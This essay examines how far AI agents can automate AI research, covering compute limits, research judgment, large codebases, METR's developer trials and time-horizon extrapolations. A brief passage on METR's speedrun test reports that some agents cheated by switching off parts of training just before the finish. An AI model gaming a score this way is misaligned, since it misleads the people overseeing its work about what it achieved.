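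A shortage of compute doesn't stop progress either. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* recounts that the Chinese company DeepSeek had limited access to the best chips, yet the final training run of its V3 model took only about 2.8 million chip-hours. That figure leaves out the experiments that led to the design, which are what matter to the question of whether compute limits research.

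### Physical limits and present practice

Part of the limit is physical. Calculations take time and energy, a chip can do only so many per second, and an experiment has no result until it has run. Davidson mentions a toy counterexample, probably Ryan Greenblatt's, but says it isn't feasible in practice. In it, an unlimited number of AI researchers do a neural network's arithmetic in their heads and so need no experiment. These researchers would themselves run on chips, and would use far more of them than the experiment would.

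The rest depends on how people do research now. The requirement that a decisive test use 1% of the largest run is a judgment about which evidence to trust, and better methods of extrapolation could change it. The three-month length of a training run is partly a commercial choice. Physical limits mostly determine how long it takes to build a chip factory, but managers decide how to divide the chips between experiments and serving customers.

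Part of this barrier will last, but nobody knows how large that part is. The two sides are closer than their arguments suggest. In 2025 Davidson gave a 10–40% chance that AI software could improve 100,000-fold within a year on existing hardware, and wondered whether this was a disagreement with Epoch AI at all. Epoch AI's newsletter put the chance of improvement on that scale at about 15%. In a debate that Patel hosted in November (*AI researchers debate what we should do next*, 2026), Erdil put the chance of a runaway software loop in the next three years at 10–20%, while the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, who argued the other side, put it above 50%.

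## The view that research judgment will remain the limit

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, doubt that AI will soon be able to do a researcher's thinking, which people arguing over compute mostly assume it can. In their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they compare AI with electricity and expect it to transform the economy over decades. They think AI improves fastest at work where a program can check for success, which isn't possible for a lot of research.

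### What a program can't score

If a company announced that its AI had built its own successor, that could mean two very different things, as Narayanan pointed out in *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a keynote to a machine learning conference in Seoul. The AI might have suggested many small changes to the design or the data, tested them automatically and kept whatever helped. Narayanan calls this glorified hyperparameter search, referring to the automated tuning of a model's settings that researchers have done for years. Or AI might have replaced the creativity of the hundreds of thousands of people worldwide whose ideas go into AI systems. Narayanan thinks automation could soon greatly improve the easily measured qualities, such as speed and efficiency, but that we could infer little about the rest from those gains.

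In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) list research steps that an agent can't complete by pursuing a higher score: choosing which hypotheses to consider, deciding what evidence would settle a question, and recognising when an approach has failed and it should start again. In the made-up project about putting the hardest mathematics problems last, a program can score the finished model on a mathematics test. But if the new ordering does worse in its first small run, no program can determine whether the idea was bad or the experiment was too weak to show anything. When Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two real research questions, the agents repeatedly dropped ideas too early. However, the core members of the research team admit that they are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near.

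Having a score doesn't remove the need for judgment either. *AI Safety Isn't So Unique*, an essay on automating research, argues that the important question is which metric improved. A team can accidentally train on the test data, or pick a benchmark that favors its method. One of the essay's examples is ChatGPT's habit of flattering users. In the long run, the only real sign of a good technique is that other people use it or build on it, and that takes far too long to happen for it to serve as a training signal.

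Narayanan goes further and calls creativity "the epitome of an unverifiable task". This seems too strong, because a mathematical proof can depend on a very original idea and still be checked line by line. Narayanan mentions the Erdős problems, a collection of open mathematical questions, as a possible exception. The lack of a way to check results seems to hold AI back more than the need for originality does.

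Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that some bottlenecks become visible only once they start to slow progress. Few people saw how important high-quality training environments would be until models began to learn from them, or how much energy infrastructure data centres would need until companies were spending hundreds of billions of dollars on them. Research may contain other slow steps that nobody notices because something else is slower, and by Amdahl's law they would take up a growing share of the total time as the rest sped up.

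This is a good reason to distrust any complete list of barriers, including one that ends in full automation. But we can't infer from it how large the unseen barriers are or how long they would last. Neither example involved something only people could supply, and AI now helps with one of them by generating training environments.

### Two fruit pickers

Agents make real improvements to AI systems. In *Does AI speed up research?* (2026), Iyer and a co-author argue that these are mostly the easy ones, and that research taste remains the main bottleneck. They rely on a model that Cunningham and Shetty, both of METR, present in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (2026).

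In the model, a person and a robot pick apples from a tree. The robot is cheaper, but it can reach only the low branches, while the person can reach all of them. Each may have picked four apples, yet they leave different trees behind, because the robot has used up the fruit within its reach and the person has taken some from every height. The apples stand for possible improvements to an algorithm. If *λ* is the share of apples that the robot can reach, the share still on the tree is

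*λ*e<sup>−(*h* + *a*)</sup> + (1 − *λ*)e<sup>−*h*</sup>

where *h* is the person's total effort multiplied by the rate at which that effort finds apples, and *a* is the same for the robot. The first term covers the low apples, which both can pick. The robot's effort doesn't appear in the second term, so no amount of it brings down the high ones.

Cunningham and Shetty estimated that, as of March 2026, an agent could find improvements to a leading algorithm worth about a week of expert labour. Later in the same text they write "around a month", on what they call a very loose reading of the evidence. Two agent runs, however, are worth less than two weeks of expert labour. If the possible improvements were 100 apples on a tree, with ten within the agent's reach, an expert might pick 9% of all the remaining apples each week, and the agent 90% of the remaining low ones each run. Starting from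 a full tree, either would pick nine apples the first time, but a second run would add only 0.9, compared with about 8.2 for a second week of expert labour.

| Expert weeks or agent runs | Apples picked by an expert alone | Apples picked by agents alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 9 |
| 2 | 17.2 | 9.9 |
| 4 | 31.4 | 10 |

The agent's first run yields as many apples as a full week of expert work, but all later runs together can add at most one more apple. The expert is still useful after the agent has finished, since one run followed by one expert week yields 17.2 apples, the same as two expert weeks.

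In most economic models of AI research, AI either makes each researcher faster or acts as extra researchers, so better AI permanently speeds up progress. In the apple-picking model, by contrast, a new agent gives a one-off gain, and then progress returns to the pace that people set.

Early evidence fits this view. In March 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had an agent work for about two days on the training code of a small language model. It tried roughly 700 changes and found about 20 that helped, which together made training about 11% faster. Many were adjustments to settings. In the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small model as quickly as possible, an optimiser called Muon, invented by people, had cut training time by 21%, while Cunningham and Shetty describe two contributions from AI systems that saved about 1% each. Cunningham (2026), in *Expenditure on Agents*,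 sees the same pattern more broadly, in that agents can usually either do a task more cheaply than people or not do it at all.

In July, METR measured how far agents could get on the speedrun by themselves. It estimated that people needed about $2,500 of labour for each further 1% of speed, then looked for the budget at which agents and people would achieve the same improvement. For the agents it tested, this budget was between zero and $3,000. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were noise, and disappeared when METR tested their final code again. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 made real gains, but these were small compared with the total human effort on the contest, which the news site The Decoder puts at about $250,000. The contest's maintainer praised one of GPT-5.5's optimisations but considered most of the other ideas parameter tweaking. METR tested only agents working alone, so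 the result doesn't show how much they could add to a person's work.

Iyer and a co-author conclude that AI lacks the taste to find groundbreaking ideas. That may be true, but the apple model can't establish it, because it defines a low apple as an improvement that an agent can reach and doesn't explain why the others are out of reach. The reason could be poor judgment, a short time horizon or the price of experiments. Agents' reach also grows. In METR's tests, older AI models found nothing, while their successors found improvements worth thousands of dollars. If companies release new AI models often enough, a series of one-off gains will look like steady acceleration. Cunningham and Shetty also describe how the process could sustain itself, with each generation of agents finding enough improvements to make the next generation's gain larger than its own.

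How much AI assistance can speed up progress depends on how many improvements are just beyond current reach, and that probably differs from one part of AI development to another. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) expect AI to help more where checking results takes few resources, as in running a trained model more efficiently, than where it takes many, as in designing new architectures. They warn that this could produce growth spurts. For instance, if low-level code already gets 50% of the possible performance out of a chip, perfect code could only double it, and further progress would have to come from parts that AI helps less. But two of the economists, writing for METR, said that the evidence for this and the other bottlenecks they had studied was not overwhelming, and that they couldn't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

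### Three meanings of "irreducible judgment"

People who expect judgment to remain the limit may mean three different things by "judgment", and only one of them would still require a person if AI had perfect skill and unlimited compute.

Some people use "research judgment" to mean a skill that present training can't teach. Iyer and the co-author cite Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, who thinks that taste comes from experience and from learning efficiently from it. Taste is partly an intuition that an odd result matters and partly the knowledge needed to judge whether an explanation is plausible. AI can read plenty about past research, but it can't replay the history of a field in a training environment to find out which neglected ideas would have worked. This obstacle is serious but not necessarily permanent, because people do acquire the skill, and a better training method might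 teach it to a model. One early step would be to define the skill well enough to test it. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey of the field, describes a first formal theory of "interestingness", the ability to recognise in advance which tasks could lead to further progress.

Others mean uncertainty that nobody could resolve without running the experiment. Cunningham (2025), in *Landscape Shrouded in Clouds*, imagines innovation as a search for high ground in a landscape the searcher can't see. If the heights are random, intelligence doesn't help, and the only limit is how many places one can test. If the landscape has a hidden structure, AI could help a great deal. Karpathy's agent needed about 35 trials for each success. In a random landscape, even the best researcher would need about 35. But if half the failures shared a flaw that a good researcher could recognise beforehand,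 that researcher would need only about 18.

Only more tests can reduce the uncertainty that remains after the best possible guess, so compute is the limit there. Narayanan thinks a surprising number of tasks resemble predicting the weather a year ahead, where no intelligence could do much better than we do now. We need evidence to tell whether choosing experiments is one of these tasks. If some people or models consistently predict results better than others, there is some structure to learn.

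The last meaning of research judgment is choosing what is worth building. Narayanan compares the future of research to the move from rowing boats to ships with engines: people stop rowing and spend their time deciding where to go. A very capable AI could estimate what each course would probably cost and achieve, but skill can't settle which outcome a company should prefer, so the issue is who should decide. Narayanan opposes automating peer review because it would give AI systems control over the direction of the field. In an interview quoted in *AI Links, 7/18/2026* (Kling, 2026), Narayanan also predicts that people will keep the tasks nobody can specify precisely, because of "unknown unknowns". That prediction is about what people will be willing to hand over, and a company in a hurry may be willing to hand over more.

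Such choices need not take long. A board can set a goal in an afternoon and let agents pursue it for a year. These choices slow research only if people insist on understanding each set of results before choosing the next step. Narayanan wants people to do this, and regards human understanding as part of the purpose of science. A laboratory that shared this aim could progress only as fast as its staff could learn, however good its models were. This barrier would be institutional, and a competitor that did not share the aim could avoid it.

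### Feedback and cheap trials

The main reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that AI can learn judgment from feedback, as people do, even if no program can score a research paper perfectly. *AI Safety Isn't So Unique* proposes training good habits instead, such as making predictions, checking one's own work and considering other approaches, in the hope that they carry over to research that is hard to grade. Good conversation has no single formula either, yet companies trained models to converse well by combining several imperfect methods. Human researchers also learn without waiting for verdicts on hundreds of their own papers, although many never become very good. The essay acknowledges that it has no concrete recipe. Kirgis and colleagues agree that if a model could reliably judge the quality of research, using its verdicts in training could bring quick progress.

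AI may not need excellent judgment when experiments are cheap, because it can make up for bad choices by running more trials. Karpathy's agent used 700 trials to find 20 improvements. A researcher with superb taste who succeeded once in every five trials would have needed only 100. But each trial took about five minutes on one chip, so the extra 600 took about 50 hours of chip time. At $3 an hour, that is $150, much less than the researcher's salary for the same period. If each trial had cost $1 million, however, the extra 600 would have cost $600 million.

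The value of good judgment depends largely on how much a test costs. According to METR, some changes to pre-training can take millions of dollars of compute to test properly. With only average judgment, a laboratory would run more of these tests on ideas that fail, and one short of chips may not have enough compute to do so.

An agent that runs many trials also needs a score it can't game. In METR's speedrun test, part of the apparent progress was noise, because an agent that tries hundreds of changes will find some that look good by luck. The Decoder reports that some agents also cheated, for example by switching off parts of the training just before the finish. Rerunning the trials with the best results removes most of the noise, but somebody who remembers the score's purpose still has to check whether a real improvement in the score is useful in practice.

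It is also unclear how often the hard kind of judgment matters. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of the work at leading AI companies is open-ended and how much is improving well-defined measures. If most of the work is improving such measures, as Clark believes, a lack of judgment would hold AI back much less. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* notes that none of the sceptics' formal results limits what AI can achieve under human direction.

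## Large codebases and long projects

Even an agent with excellent judgment has to learn how a company's code works before changing it. People build up this knowledge over years. A model has general knowledge from training, but it can use details about a particular project only while they are in its context window.

Big projects don't fit in a model's context window, which is measured in tokens, pieces of text usually a little shorter than a word. At roughly ten tokens per line, a codebase of 1.1 million lines is about 11 million tokens. In March 2026, Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 had windows of one million tokens, and earlier models were limited to 200,000.

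### Why long inputs cause trouble

The first problem is cost. The Decoder's *Anthropic claims context engineering beats prompt engineering when managing AI agents* explains that every token in a transformer relates to every other token, so the number of relationships grows with the square of the input's length. An input of a million tokens is five times as long as one of 200,000 but has 25 times as many relationships. Agents also work in many steps, and the model processes the whole window at each one. In November 2026, Anthropic charged $8 per million input tokens for Claude Fable 5.2. At that price, a hundred steps with a million tokens in the window would cost $800, before any discount for repeated text.

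Models also recall the contents of their context window less accurately as it fills, a problem known as context rot. Other text in the window makes the relevant line harder to find, and a large codebase contains many distractions, such as several functions with nearly identical names when only one is still in use.

*Context engineering* (Isabella He, 2026), a guide from Anthropic, shows how quickly a context window fills. An agent had to compare eight review documents on ageing research, each about 41,000 tokens long. Its context held 166,000 tokens after the first four and 333,000 after all eight. A model with a 200,000-token window would have stopped in the middle of the task. Sonnet 4.6 had room to finish, but by the end file contents made up 96% of the text in its window, and it had already taken notes on most of them.

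An agent loses the contents of its context window when a session ends. Unless a record of what it decided and why carries over to the next session, the agent may undo a deliberate choice that looks like a mistake.

### Five remedies and what each one loses

A longer context window is the simplest remedy, and a window of a million tokens can hold a medium-sized program. But cost and waiting time rise with the length of the input, and the model's recall still gets worse as the window fills.

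Agents search a large codebase instead of reading all of it, much as people do. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* describes how an agent can use file names, folders and timestamps to decide what to open next, so that it keeps only the parts it needs in context. The software around the model can also replace old file contents with a short placeholder, and the agent can reopen the file if necessary. Searching during the task is slower than having the right passages ready in advance, and it can miss things the agent has no reason to look for. For example, an agent that changes how a function rounds numbers can easily find the code that calls the function, but it may never open a script in another folder that depends on the old rounding.

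Searching limits how much file content builds up, but the agent's reasoning and its conversation with the user build up too. When the window is nearly full, the model can summarise the session so far and continue from the summary. Engineers call this compaction, and Anthropic's version starts at 150,000 tokens by default. Isabella He describes it as "lossy by design". A good summary keeps the main decisions and open questions, but it may drop a detail that becomes important only later. Each summary replaces the one before it, so losses can accumulate. If every summary kept 95% of the details that would turn out to matter, about 60% would be left after ten summaries.

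Notes saved in a file survive both compaction and the end of a session, and the agent reads them when it starts again. They are the most direct remedy for forgotten decisions, but the agent has to judge in advance what it will need, and notes can go out of date as the code changes.

The last remedy is to divide the work. A lead agent gives parts of the job to other agents, each with its own window, and gets back only summaries. This keeps the lead agent's window small and lets the others work at the same time. But the lead agent doesn't see the evidence behind the summaries, and agents that can't see one another's work may make choices that don't fit together. For this reason, Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, advises that sub-agents avoid making decisions, according to an online guide also called *Context Engineering*. That is a serious restriction because programming constantly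 requires small decisions.

### Current results

Older scores are a poor guide to how well these remedies now work. SWE-bench, the first benchmark in Clark's list, tests only individual bug fixes, though in real codebases. OpenAI released a checked version, SWE-bench Verified, in August 2024 and retired it in February 2026. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) describes wider problems with such benchmarks: models may have been trained on the answers, some reference answers are wrong, and some tests check for requirements that the task doesn't mention.

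Four newer benchmarks use longer or less familiar tasks: Pigott's *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), Catasta's *ViBench 2.0* (2026), Specific Labs' *Real-SWE Benchmark* (2026) and Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*.

| Benchmark | Task | Best published result |
|---|---|---|
| ExpertCrowd-SWE (November 2026) | Make a change in a large, unfamiliar open-source project | 67.3%, with partial credit (Opus 5.5) |
| ViBench 2.0 (November 2026) | Build a web product through a series of feature requests | 65% of builds fully working |
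| Real-SWE (September 2026) | Make a change in a company's private codebase | 38.8% (Fable 5.1) |
| MirrorCode (June 2026) | Rebuild a whole program without seeing its code | 56% at launch (Opus 4.7) |

ExpertCrowd-SWE most directly tests whether models can work with unfamiliar code. Practising engineers wrote its 100 requests for changes to 87 projects. The median request is 148 words, and the median reference solution changes 471 lines. On 80 of the tasks, no model earned full credit in all five of its attempts. But Pigott selected tasks that are difficult for current models, so the scores don't measure how often agents fail at ordinary changes.

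ViBench tests whether a product still works after it has grown through many requests. Catasta, whose company Replit sells a platform for building software with agents, had models build 17 products through 241 feature requests. The three strongest models passed up to 98% of the test plans but delivered a fully working product at most 65% of the time. Occasional mistakes are enough to explain this gap, even if the models never lost track of the project as it grew. Products have 32 test plans on average, and if each plan had an independent 2% chance of failing, only 52% of products would pass them all. The models are also improving quickly. Over three releases of one model family, the success rate on the public products rose from 3% to 53%, while the cost of each build fell by more than half.

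MirrorCode, which Epoch AI developed with METR, requires the longest continuous work. An agent has to write a new version of a program without seeing the original code, though it can run the program and read its documentation. The new version must give exactly the same output on every test, including hidden ones. Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit of about 16,000 lines, in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI believes the job would take an engineer without AI 2 to 17 weeks. The best versions failed one of the 2,001 tests, so Epoch AI calls them near-perfect. On one of the largest tasks, an agent worked for 19 days without human help, at a cost of $2,600.

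At launch, every model still failed on the most complex programs, according to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*. Clark's newsletter, Import AI (2026), quotes an estimate that the leading models of a year earlier would have scored about 30% and managed only simpler programs, such as a calendar utility. Epoch AI's current leaderboard uses different tasks and budgets, so its scores aren't comparable with these.

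MirrorCode's agents use compaction to keep working after their context windows fill, which shows that a full window no longer has to end a project. Two features of the benchmark make the result less general. Models have probably seen some of the original programs in training, although Epoch AI found that they rebuilt several programs they showed no sign of having memorised and failed on others that they had memorised. The task also comes with an almost complete specification, and an agent that doesn't know or forgets how the program behaves can run it to find out.

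Agents working on Real-SWE have no such reference. The tasks cover areas such as billing and tax, and a solution has to follow the company's own rules and coding conventions. The low best score is consistent with local knowledge being a large part of the difficulty, but the benchmark has only ten tasks, and they may be hard for other reasons.

### METR's trial with experienced developers

Benchmarks usually test agents without human help. METR instead measured how much AI helped people who already knew a large codebase, though its first result, from early 2025, is now out of date. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 experienced developers from well-known open-source projects. On average, the projects were ten years old and had more than 1.1 million lines of code, and the developers had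 worked on them for five years. The developers supplied 246 real tasks of about two hours each. For each task, the researchers randomly decided whether the developer could use AI, which usually meant the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

Tasks took 19% longer with AI. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still thought it had cut their time by 20%.

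Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes and found evidence for five:

- Developers were too optimistic about AI, and may have used it where it didn't help.
- They knew their projects so well that AI had little to add.
- The projects were large and complex. Developers described AI making stray edits in unrelated parts of the code.
- The AI was unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions, and 56% said that they often had to make major changes to its code.
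- The AI lacked knowledge that the developers had never written down. One explained that a model wouldn't know to keep a particular line because of an odd case of backwards compatibility.

The trial was too small to separate these causes, and the researchers caution against relying on any one of them. Better models should reduce the third and fourth. The second depends on the person as much as on the AI, and developers reported that AI was more useful where they knew less. One developer who had never worked with Git hooks, which are scripts that run automatically at certain points when someone saves or shares code, estimated that AI saved three hours. Even after five years on a project, nobody remembers all of a million lines, and another developer learned from Cursor about a helper function in their own codebase.

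METR started a larger trial in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who together completed more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) published the results in February:

| Group | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Returning developers, late 2025 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
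| New recruits, late 2025 | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both later intervals include zero. METR still thinks AI was probably speeding developers up by then, and by more than these figures suggest, because the trial missed the people and tasks that AI helped most. Some developers wouldn't take part if they had to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made recruitment harder. Among those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 without it. Developers also struggled to report how long a task took when they worked on something else while an agent ran. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes the method as "now unreliable".

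A reanalysis supports the suspicion about missing tasks. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimated a speedup of 6% overall and 12% on tasks where developers had expected AI to save substantial time. If developers held back many more such tasks than others, the true average speedup was higher. But 12% is still modest, and TFD could analyse only the tasks developers were willing to submit.

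The later trial also gives little support to the idea that codebase size was still the main obstacle. If it had been, AI should have helped the new recruits more than the returning developers, because the recruits came from a wider range of projects, including smaller and newer ones. The recruits' estimated gain was smaller, though the intervals overlap so much that the difference may be chance.

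### Eight hundred fixes

Agents may now have an advantage over people in unfamiliar code. Anthropic says Claude's 800 fixes in April 2026 would have taken a person an estimated four years, partly because solving other people's bugs is slow and people struggle to hold so much unfamiliar context in their heads.

Four years is about 1,000 working days, so the estimate allows a day and a quarter per fix. That is believable if the engineer has to learn new code each time, but it is one engineer's guess, and nobody did the work by hand for comparison. The short time per fix also suggests that this was many short jobs rather than one long project. Agents could probably make many of the fixes without remembering the others, and the error rate showed whether the fixes were working.

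Migrating a codebase to a new language or system requires more consistency, because a choice made in one file affects many others. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the new model helped Anthropic's engineers complete migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible. This is stronger evidence that agents can handle scale, but it doesn't show that they can do so alone, since engineers took part.

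### Knowledge nobody wrote down

The length of a codebase looks like a temporary barrier, and models seem to have overcome much of it already. Agents can search code that is too long to read at once, and newer models can work through larger projects than earlier ones could. But larger context windows won't help when the information a model needs was never written down.

Suppose someone at the company in the made-up project had already tried putting the hardest mathematics problems last. The result was poor, but only because a bug made the program repeat some problems. The person never recorded the bug and has since left. An agent could read every file the company has and still conclude that the idea had failed.

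Research on instruction files for agents supports the distinction between long text and missing text. Companies often give an agent a file that describes the codebase. Tessl's *Context Engineering* reports findings from ETH Zurich that such a file helps when it is short and contains only what the agent can't discover for itself, such as particular commands and constraints. Removing a section on the code's overall structure, which the agent could already work out, saved tokens without changing the agent's behaviour.

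Missing knowledge may also help explain why agents still fall short in ordinary jobs. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI and found that none met the organisation's standard for an employee. But a model can miss that standard for many reasons, and the result doesn't show how much better the models would do if they knew what the staff know.

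This part of the barrier doesn't fit neatly into either class. A perfectly capable researcher who joined the company that morning wouldn't know about the bug either, so better models alone won't remove the problem. But it isn't durable in the way that waiting for an experiment is, because the company could have removed it with one paragraph of notes. Agents may even make such gaps rarer, since their work leaves a transcript that a company can keep and search. For knowledge that is already lost, an agent can ask colleagues or, if the experiment is cheap enough, repeat it. (Restricted access to written information is a separate, institutional problem.)

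### What would settle how much is left

A direct experiment would give the same model the same changes to make under three conditions: a short context window with basic search, a long window with the best search tools, and the same long window and tools plus an experienced maintainer who answers questions. If the longer window and better search raised the model's score, length would still be a barrier, and if the maintainer's answers raised it further, the model would also have been missing unwritten knowledge.

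Skilled people who are new to the project should try the same tasks. If an agent matched them but did worse than the maintainers, it would probably lack only what any newcomer lacks. The experiment would also need equally difficult tasks in small codebases, because models can fail there too. In *Revisiting bottlenecks in automated AI research*, a developer who worked on Google's PaLM 2 describes models failing to reproduce a paper with only about 500 lines of code. The models followed false leads and made wrong assumptions to get around errors, even though the program would have fit in any context window.

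Measuring how much AI speeds up experienced developers is harder now that many don't want to work without it. METR is considering shorter, more intensive trials with better pay. It could also set the tasks itself to stop developers holding any back, but they might then be less familiar with the work, and that familiarity made the first trial informative. Or it could assign each developer to work entirely with AI or entirely without it. Developers would then be less selective about which tasks they submit, but fewer would agree to take part, and the trial would be less likely to detect a real effect.

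None of these designs would test whether agents remember their own decisions. ViBench evaluates only the finished product, so a failure there could come from forgetting an earlier choice or from an ordinary mistake in carrying out the last request. A better test would have the agent make a decision early in a project, for a reason no longer visible in the code, and then check whether the agent still follows that decision after several compactions and a new session.

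## From longer task horizons to messy research

To finish a long project, an agent must remember its earlier decisions and avoid mistakes, or find and repair them, throughout the work. METR measures this with the time horizon, the length of task that an agent has a 50% chance of completing. On current trends, it will pass a working month in 2027 or 2028. But METR's tasks mostly have clear instructions and automatic scoring, while much research is messy, with unclear goals, changing conditions, serious consequences for mistakes, or results that no program can check. How soon agents can take over a month of research depends on how large the gap is between their performance on the two kinds of work, and whether it is growing.

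### How METR measures a time horizon

In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, skilled professionals first attempt self-contained tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. A task's length is the geometric mean of their successful times, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, it counts as a two-hour task. An agent then tries each task six times with the same instructions, and a program scores the results. The agent's own working time doesn't count, and is usually several times shorter than a person's.

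METR then fits a curve to each agent's results. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write it as

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *α* − *β* log<sub>2</sub> *t*

where *p* is the agent's chance of completing a task of length *t*. A more capable agent has a higher *α*, and *β* measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. At the 50% horizon, success and failure are equally likely, so both sides equal zero. At the 80% horizon the odds of success are four to one, and both sides equal the natural logarithm of four, about 1.39.

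*tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) quotes METR's time horizons for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. These imply a *β* of about 0.56, so doubling a task's length from 2 hours 17 minutes to 4 hours 34 minutes lowers predicted success from 50% to 36%. Predicted success falls gradually as tasks get longer, with no length at which the agent suddenly stops being useful.

METR's human testers don't know the projects, so it compares them to new hires or freelancers. A regular employee would often finish sooner, so an eight-hour horizon covers less than a day of that employee's work. Many small jobs, such as Claude's 800 fixes at Anthropic, don't count as one long task.

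The human times are the weakest part of the data, especially for long tasks. Nguyen and Fithian report that METR had no valid human times for 29% of its 228 tasks and used an expert's estimate instead. When METR (2026) revised its tasks in January, only five of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours had measured times.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested how much this matters. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. Counting people's failed attempts would raise the horizons by 28% to 47%. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, because an error that affects all models equally shifts the trend line without changing its slope. ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, which could make the slope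 wrong too.

### From a seven-month doubling to a four-month one

METR's first estimate, in March 2025, was that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR revised the long-run doubling time to 196 days, which is slightly shorter, but horizons for models released since 2024 had doubled about every four months. Doubling every four months multiplies the horizon by eight in a year, compared with 3.3 for doubling every seven months.

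By early 2026, few of the tasks were still hard enough to separate one strong model from another, so estimates for the best models became very uncertain. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In May, METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

METR responded with harder tasks and published the new results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling every 3.6 months. In January, Cotra had forecast a horizon of 24 hours for the end of 2026, with a 20% chance of more than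 about 40 hours, so progress was near the top of what a well-informed forecaster expected.

However, most of the human times in the new set are experts' estimates, so "a working week" is a less reliable figure than GPT-5's two hours. The new tasks can distinguish among strong models better than the old ones, but if those estimates are wrong, the horizon is wrong by the same factor.

Equal steps on METR's scale may not be equally hard, either. Nguyen and Fithian found that 30-minute tasks were hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks, so a model's horizon could grow a great deal in that range with little gain in ability. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Above 30 minutes, the relationship between task length and difficulty is close to the straight line that METR assumes. This is mildly reassuring for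 extrapolation, although METR's older tasks included very few that take more than a day.

### Extrapolating to a working month

The last result from the older tasks is for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives its horizon as at least 16 hours. A working month is about 167 hours, 10.4 times as long as 16 hours, so the horizon has to double 3.4 times (log<sub>2</sub>(10.4)). That takes about 14 months at the fast rate and 24 at the slow one, so the horizon would reach a month in about June 2027 or April 2028.

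Seven months after April, the horizon would be about 54 hours at the fast rate and 32 at the slow one. The November result of a 40-hour week falls between the two, but this is only a rough check because the tasks had changed and the starting point was a lower limit. Starting again from 40 hours in November, a one-month horizon is 2.1 doublings away, or about 8 months at the fast rate and 14 at the slow one, so the dates hardly change.

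If agents' horizons on messy tasks are ten times shorter, that adds log<sub>2</sub>(10), or 3.3, doublings. A slower growth rate would matter more:

| Time per doubling | From 16 hours to a month | From 1.6 hours to a month |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 14 months | 27 months |
| 7 months | 24 months | 47 months |
| 12 months | 41 months | 80 months |

If time horizons on clean tasks double every four months, a constant tenfold penalty on messy tasks amounts to a delay of about 13 months. But if horizons on messy tasks double only every twelve months, then after two years horizons have grown 64-fold on clean tasks and fourfold on messy ones, and the tenfold gap has become 160-fold. Someone who relied only on METR's main chart would then overestimate AI's progress on research by more each month.

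Thomas Kwa, a main author of METR's original paper, has another reservation about long extrapolations, which is that METR's tasks are self-contained, while most month-long projects involve working with other people and answering a manager's questions. It isn't clear how much of this collaborative work an agent with a month-long horizon should be able to do, and METR had no such tasks to test agents on.

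### What messiness costs

In its original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR rated tasks on 16 features of messiness, such as whether mistakes are irreversible and whether the environment changes during the work. Among tasks of similar length, agents did worse on the messier ones. But their success improved about as fast on the messier half of the tasks as on the cleaner half, which is what one would expect if messiness causes a fixed delay.

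METR later found similar growth in other domains, though the horizons differed widely. Kwa puts horizons for visual computer use, such as clicking through a website, at 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software. This pattern also supports a fixed penalty, but even the messier half of METR's tasks was fairly clean. No task had more than 8 of the 16 messiness features, while METR thought that writing a good research paper would have between 9 and 15.

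The scoring method also matters. In a follow-up study in August 2025, METR gave an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 real tasks from large open-source projects. Its code passed the maintainers' tests 38% of the time, but METR judged none of it good enough to merge without changes. The agent had often left out tests or documentation, or ignored the project's formatting. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix the versions that passed.

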